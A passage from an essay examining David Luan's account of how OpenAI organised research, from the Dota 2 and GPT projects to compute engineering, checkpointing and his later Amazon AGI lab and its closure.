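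*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program. The program learned by playing against itself for ten months from June 2018. This took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, but nearly 30 times as much as training a version of GPT-3 close in size to GPT-2. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. The games had restrictions, including a choice of only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

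The bet reached its stated goal but led to nothing comparable to the GPT models. The program could only play Dota 2. The company did get some lasting benefit, since the project gave it experience with very long training runs, and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, worked on it.

The robotics team reused the Dota project's training system to teach a robot hand to handle objects. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the hand in simulation, varying the simulated physics so that it would also work in the real world. A conventional program worked out the moves for the hand to carry out. The hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

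OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020 and moved the team to other projects, VentureBeat reported the following July. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that OpenAI could make huge progress wherever it had plenty of data, which robotics didn't offer. Moving the team is what Luan says a portfolio allocator should do, although he had left OpenAI by then.

Including GPT-3, OpenAI made one large bet that changed the field, one that met its goal but didn't lead much further, and one that it shut down. That is a good record for research, but it makes Luan's explanation vulnerable to survivorship bias. If many labs each made three large bets, and each bet had a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough, about half the labs would get none, and few interviewers would ask their former managers how they had worked. A fair test would compare labs that concentrated their resources with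 labs that didn't, including the failures, but nobody seems to have done one. OpenAI also hasn't published how it divided its chips among projects in those years, so it is hard to say how concentrated it was.

Luan has come to doubt that winning one bet helps much with the next. In the February 2025 podcast interview, he said he used to expect a lead in text models to compound into a lead in multimodal models, reasoning and agents, but had seen "so little compounding". He said that winning one bet is correlated with winning the next but does not guarantee it.

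### Where GPT came from

GPT itself began as a small bet. In April 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They had spent a month on four GPUs training a pre-transformer network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had trained it to. This "sentiment neuron" helped the model reach 91.8% accuracy on a standard test of film reviews, above the previous best of 90.2%.

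The result suggested that a network could learn something about meaning just by predicting text. Radford then switched to the transformer and, with three colleagues, produced GPT-1. Training took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI published GPT-1 on 11 June 2018. Less than three weeks later it began the Dota 2 run, which used about 800 times as much compute, so its use of compute that summer suggested that games were its priority.

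The transformer also started small. Its inventors trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Luan acknowledges that Google's way of working produced the transformer. According to Recall's summary of his June 2024 interview, he credited Google Brain's early dominance to hiring brilliant scientists and letting them work on whatever they liked. Shazeer told Patel that the ideas behind the transformer were "in the air", but that "you need some group to go do it".

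A narrower version of Luan's claim is more believable. Concentrating people and compute mattered after February 2019, when GPT-2 had given OpenAI a good reason to think that a larger model would be better. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had trained a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, while Google, which already had T5 and Meena working, had not tried anything similar. Concentration did not produce the transformer or GPT-1, and it did not rescue robotics.

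His description of the job fits this reading, since he says he moved resources towards ideas once they had started to work. Dean described to Patel a similar approach to research at Google today, which is to test a great many ideas at a thousandth of full scale and then scale up the promising ones. The small tests take much less compute. OpenAI could have run about 800 projects the size of GPT-1 with the compute that went into OpenAI Five.

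## Research organised as engineering

Luan's third explanation for OpenAI's success is that it organised research as engineering. Researchers and engineers worked in one team, which chose a scientific result in advance and did whatever was needed to reach it. The team gave no extra credit for a new method if an old one would work. In later interviews, Luan added that a lab should replace one-off experiments with repeatable processes.

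The Apollo programme is a useful comparison because NASA had a goal before it had a rocket that could reach the Moon, and its engineers invented what they had to and reused what they could. But they knew that physics allowed a Moon landing, while OpenAI had no assurance that a bigger language model would be worth building.

Luan contrasts this approach with the years from 2012 to 2017, when, he told Latent Space, "you and your three best friends" could write a paper that changed the world. He says this changed in 2017 and that OpenAI noticed before most labs, largely because Sutskever kept insisting that data centres would one day cover the world. At OpenAI, though, the change came mostly after GPT-2. GPT-1, published in 2018, had four authors, GPT-2 had six and GPT-3 had 31. Luan says the lab believed in the new approach early but only saw clearly that it had to adopt it once results came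 in.

### One team and one job title

The idea of merging research and engineering predated Luan's time at OpenAI. In a 2021 interview with Scale AI, *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models*, Sutskever gives it as his first motive for starting the lab. He wanted "as little distinction as possible between science and engineering", because the field had matured and small-scale tinkering no longer achieved much without engineering skill. He thought the two had stayed separate because people drawn to research often had little interest in engineering, and vice versa. Sutskever was looking back six years, so hindsight may have shaped his account, but he gave it well before Luan's interviews of 2024 and 2025.

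Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that everyone at the lab had the same title, "member of the technical staff". He believes Brockman thought of it, and says OpenAI was using it before he joined. At Google Brain, by his account, people with PhDs were researchers, while software engineers handled data and implementation. He says researchers there didn't feel free to write that kind of code, so they missed what they could have learned from it. He contrasts them with Radford, who wrote his own data-collection programs and got ideas by looking closely at the data.

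Staff shared a title but still competed for credit. McGrew says academic habits led people to fight over first authorship, and OpenAI sometimes avoided the fight by listing itself first, as it did on the Dota 2 and Rubik's Cube papers. Managers also had to ask talented people to give up projects they loved, or to collaborate on a breakthrough they could have reached alone, because two or three people would reach it sooner. Luan says Google's chip market made that kind of cooperation hard there, but it evidently took effort at OpenAI too.

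Neither man credits Luan with the arrangement. According to TubeGraph, a machine-made summary of Luan's February 2025 interview, he also says OpenAI had blurred the line between research and engineering from the start. He more likely helped maintain the arrangement as the lab grew than created it.

### The GPT-2 paper's short model section

Luan told Latent Space that when he and Radford were sprinting to finish the GPT-2 paper, they thought veterans of the field would hate the section describing the model. He expected them to complain that the work had no novelty and to ask why anyone had bothered. He remembers the model section as section three, about a paragraph long, describing a standard decoder-only transformer. He is "pretty sure" it was the shortest model section in any reasonably serious machine-learning paper up to then.

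The printed paper largely supports his account. The section is a single paragraph, though it is numbered 2.3. It refers readers to GPT-1 for most of the design and lists a few small changes. It is hard to check whether any earlier paper had a shorter one.

The complaint Luan feared would have been unfair, because the paper did contain something new. Its sections on training data and on splitting text into tokens are both longer than the one on the model. OpenAI had collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least about three upvotes, using the votes as an easy filter for quality. That was useful work of the kind McGrew describes, but it doesn't look like a new theory. Luan's own complaint was that many academic papers contained "really simple ideas that are cloaked in mathematical language" and did little to move the field forward.

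### Making the chips do useful work

Luan calls this era of AI "really a story of compute". He means that a lab has to buy chips and also put as much of their computing capacity as possible into useful training. Berner and Gray's supercomputing team worked on this with engineers at Nvidia, including Bryan Catanzaro. Luan says these close ties let OpenAI learn about features of the A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, early enough to consider using them. One feature lets the chip skip multiplications when two numbers in each group of four are zero. He doesn't say whether OpenAI ever trained a model with it.

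The Sparse Transformer, a 2019 project by Child, Gray, Radford and Sutskever, illustrates the work more clearly, and that mix of people fits Luan's description well. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier token, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. One version of the Sparse Transformer compares each token with only about √n recent tokens and another √n spaced evenly through the earlier text. Information from any earlier token can still reach it in two steps, through a token in between. For a text of 16,384 tokens, this cuts the comparisons from about 134 million to about 4 million.

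Using fewer comparisons saves no time if the program still computes the full table and then discards most of it. GPUs are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so Gray wrote special kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, to divide the table into blocks and compute only the ones the model needed. The mathematical idea would have had little practical use without that code. OpenAI later used a similar pattern in alternate layers of GPT-3.

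### When a machine fails

In the February 2025 podcast interview, Luan says people are drawn to algorithms because they seem "cool and sexy", but that much of the progress came from solving engineering problems. One of his examples is keeping a giant cluster running without wasting a lot of time "if a node goes down" (a node is one machine in the cluster).

A single failure matters because the machines work in sync. Each handles part of the data or part of the model, and they combine their results before starting the next training step. If one stops, the others wait, and the run loses any progress made since engineers last saved a copy of the model.

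If each machine fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every 44 hours. Its chance of getting through a 30-day run without one is less than one in ten million, so with no saved copies, the run would almost certainly never finish.

Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which contain the parameters and everything else the cluster needs to resume. After a failure they replace the machine, load the latest checkpoint and carry on. If they save too often, the cluster spends its time saving, and if they save too rarely, it has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. A standard rule gives the best interval between saves:

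interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If training pauses for five minutes at each save, the best interval for this cluster is about 2.7 hours. The cluster then loses around 6% of its time to saving and repeated work, not counting repairs. With 4,000 machines, a failure comes every 11 hours and the loss doubles to about 12%, even though each machine is as reliable as before. An engineer who made saving four times faster would not have an exciting paper to publish, but would bring the loss back to 6%, a large gain in compute.

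### The model factory

By 2025 Luan summed up this way of working by saying that a modern lab's job is to "build a factory that reliably turns out models". He repeated the point to Heath that August. A lab that thinks this way invests in systems, processes and infrastructure that will also improve the next model, instead of focusing on one model at a time and trying tweak after tweak in the hope of a better release.

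Research at OpenAI probably wasn't very industrialized while Luan was there. In February 2025 he dated the field's move "from alchemy to industrialization" to the previous couple of years, long after he had left. Before the Microsoft demonstration, he worried because he had a new checkpoint and couldn't be sure how it would behave, which also fits the alchemy period. The GPT-3 project came closer to industrialization, with models of eight sizes built to nearly the same recipe.

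Work on a model is harder to divide than work in a factory. Luan told Heath that a company building Microsoft Word can give one person the save feature and another the cloud storage. A model can't be split up like that, because the only product is "one giant bag of weights" (weights are parameters). A choice made in pretraining can disrupt the work of the people doing RL or trying to make the finished model run faster. He says this gives model training some of the worst diseconomies of scale he has seen, outside perhaps a sports team, and he recommends tiny teams with lots of compute.

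McGrew sees research quite differently. He says researchers are artists and should act like artists, and he borrows a comparison with painting, in which the resistance of the paint shapes the picture. Both men want researchers close to the code and the machines, but McGrew's reason is that handling the material gives people ideas. A lab that cared only about repeatability could easily lose those ideas.

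Luan told his February interviewer that he had become more convinced of the value of bright, motivated people early in their careers, because the best way of working changes every couple of years and veterans can be too attached to the last one. Neither Radford nor Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on DALL-E, had a PhD, and McGrew says they learned their trade at OpenAI. But Luan also wants a few people around who remember the lessons of earlier training runs. In August 2025 he said there were probably fewer than 150 people in the world he would trust with a giant training budget.

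### Know-how that nobody publishes

Those 150 people are valuable partly because they know things that aren't in any paper. Luan told Latent Space that labs gain "hard won knowledge" only by training at the largest scale, and that much of it is never published. Some is secret, and some doesn't fit in an academic paper. At OpenAI, McGrew would read an academic paper and realise that researchers elsewhere had rediscovered something OpenAI had found long before.

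When work done this way goes unpublished, academics spend time on problems the lab has already solved, and nobody outside can check whether it solved them correctly. DeepMind could correct the advice on model size in OpenAI's scaling laws because OpenAI had published it. Otherwise, OpenAI might have gone on building oversized models for longer.

Secrecy also seems to protect a lab less than Luan's remark suggests. Sequoia Capital's interview with McGrew has two examples. OpenAI had worked for years on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but they spread to Google, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek within months. The second example involves know-how that employees take with them when they leave. Two people had worked together on computer use at OpenAI before a group left to found Anthropic. One went to Anthropic, and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's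 computer-using agent, Operator.

That may help explain why Luan has seen so little compounding from one breakthrough to the next, even though a good factory should give its owner a growing lead. He told Heath that each change of recipe gives newcomers an opening, because "the old recipes are actually baggage for the incumbents". When models began to take images as well as text, he says, labs had to discard many of the optimisations they had made for text, which helped Google's Gemini catch up. DeepSeek later skipped several stages and went straight to reasoning. If he is right, a factory helps most while the recipe stays the same, and its owner may have to rebuild much of it when the recipe changes.

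### What a fixed goal can miss

A lab can't set a goal that depends on an idea nobody has had, so one with only goal-driven teams might have been slow to find the transformer or the first GPT. Luan would leave some room for bottom-up research, but he doesn't say how much, and people with a deadline and a shortage of chips will keep finding reasons to reduce it.

How much this matters depends on how many big ideas are still missing. McGrew thinks there are none. He says that by 2020 the roadmap was fairly obvious to people inside OpenAI: more pretraining, more kinds of data, and experiments with letting models think for longer. He predicts that in 2035 people will look back and see no fundamental concept beyond transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, though he admits he half hopes he is wrong. If he is right, most of the remaining work suits teams with a fixed goal. But transformers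 came from outside OpenAI, which is some reason for a lab to keep looking for new ideas.

Luan is less certain that the main ideas are all in place. He said in February 2025 that running today's methods on a much bigger cluster wouldn't be enough, although he didn't expect the remaining problems to be as hard as replacing gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. He told Latent Space in 2024 that OpenAI's approach had dominated for only "a couple of years", and that the next advantage would go to labs that developed their models and products together with users.

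### The Amazon lab

Luan later tried this way of working at Amazon, which announced its AGI lab in San Francisco in December 2024. Amazon said the lab would first aim to develop the basic capabilities for useful agents that could act in the digital and physical worlds. GeekWire reports that the lab began with several dozen people from Adept and, according to The Information, grew to about 80 at its peak.

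The team's work had a clear goal and a repeatable method. Luan told Heath that they were building a large set of "gyms", simulated versions of workplace software such as accounting programs and medical record systems. A model would generate its own task in a gym, attempt it, and receive a reward if it succeeded. The name came from OpenAI Gym, an early collection of games and robotics tasks for reinforcement learning.

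The lab's main product was Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser, which Amazon released as a research preview in March 2025. Luan said some business customers were getting at least 95% reliability, compared with about 60% for typical agents, and that one customer had automated a 93-step testing procedure. If every step in such a procedure has to work and the steps fail independently, raising overall reliability from 60% to 95% means reducing failures from about one in 180 steps to about one in 1,800. The reliability figures are Luan's own, and he didn't say that the 95% applied to that procedure. When he left, he said Nova Act had topped research leaderboards such as REALBench, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

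In August 2025 Luan expected a "GPT for RL agents" moment in under a year. He left Amazon in February 2026, and the company closed the San Francisco site that July. Amazon did not mention any such breakthrough in its statements about the closure.

An Amazon spokesman told Reuters that large models remain among the most important things the company works on, but that it is "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*). The company didn't say how many people lost their jobs (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* interprets the closure as a retreat from the race to build the best models. Amazon told GeekWire that its frontier model research would continue under Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, and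 Nova Act was still available to customers.

Luan's time at Amazon is weak evidence about whether his approach works. He had been at OpenAI for about 14 months when GPT-2 came out and about two and a half years when GPT-3 did. He left Amazon 14 months after it announced the lab, and two and a half years from the announcement would have been the middle of 2027. Rohit Prasad, who oversaw Amazon's AGI work, had left at the end of 2025, and the company was cutting jobs in many other areas. Amazon also hasn't published how much compute the lab had, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever a large bet in Luan's sense.

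It shows how much a lab like this depends on its owner's patience. Luan told Heath that he had joined Amazon because frontier research needed a partner "who's going to go fight all the way to the end". Six months later he announced that he was leaving "to cook up something new", GeekWire reported. He wrote that AGI was close, that he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities, and that he had "a bet for what's next". He didn't name a company, and none appears in the July reports on the lab's closure.
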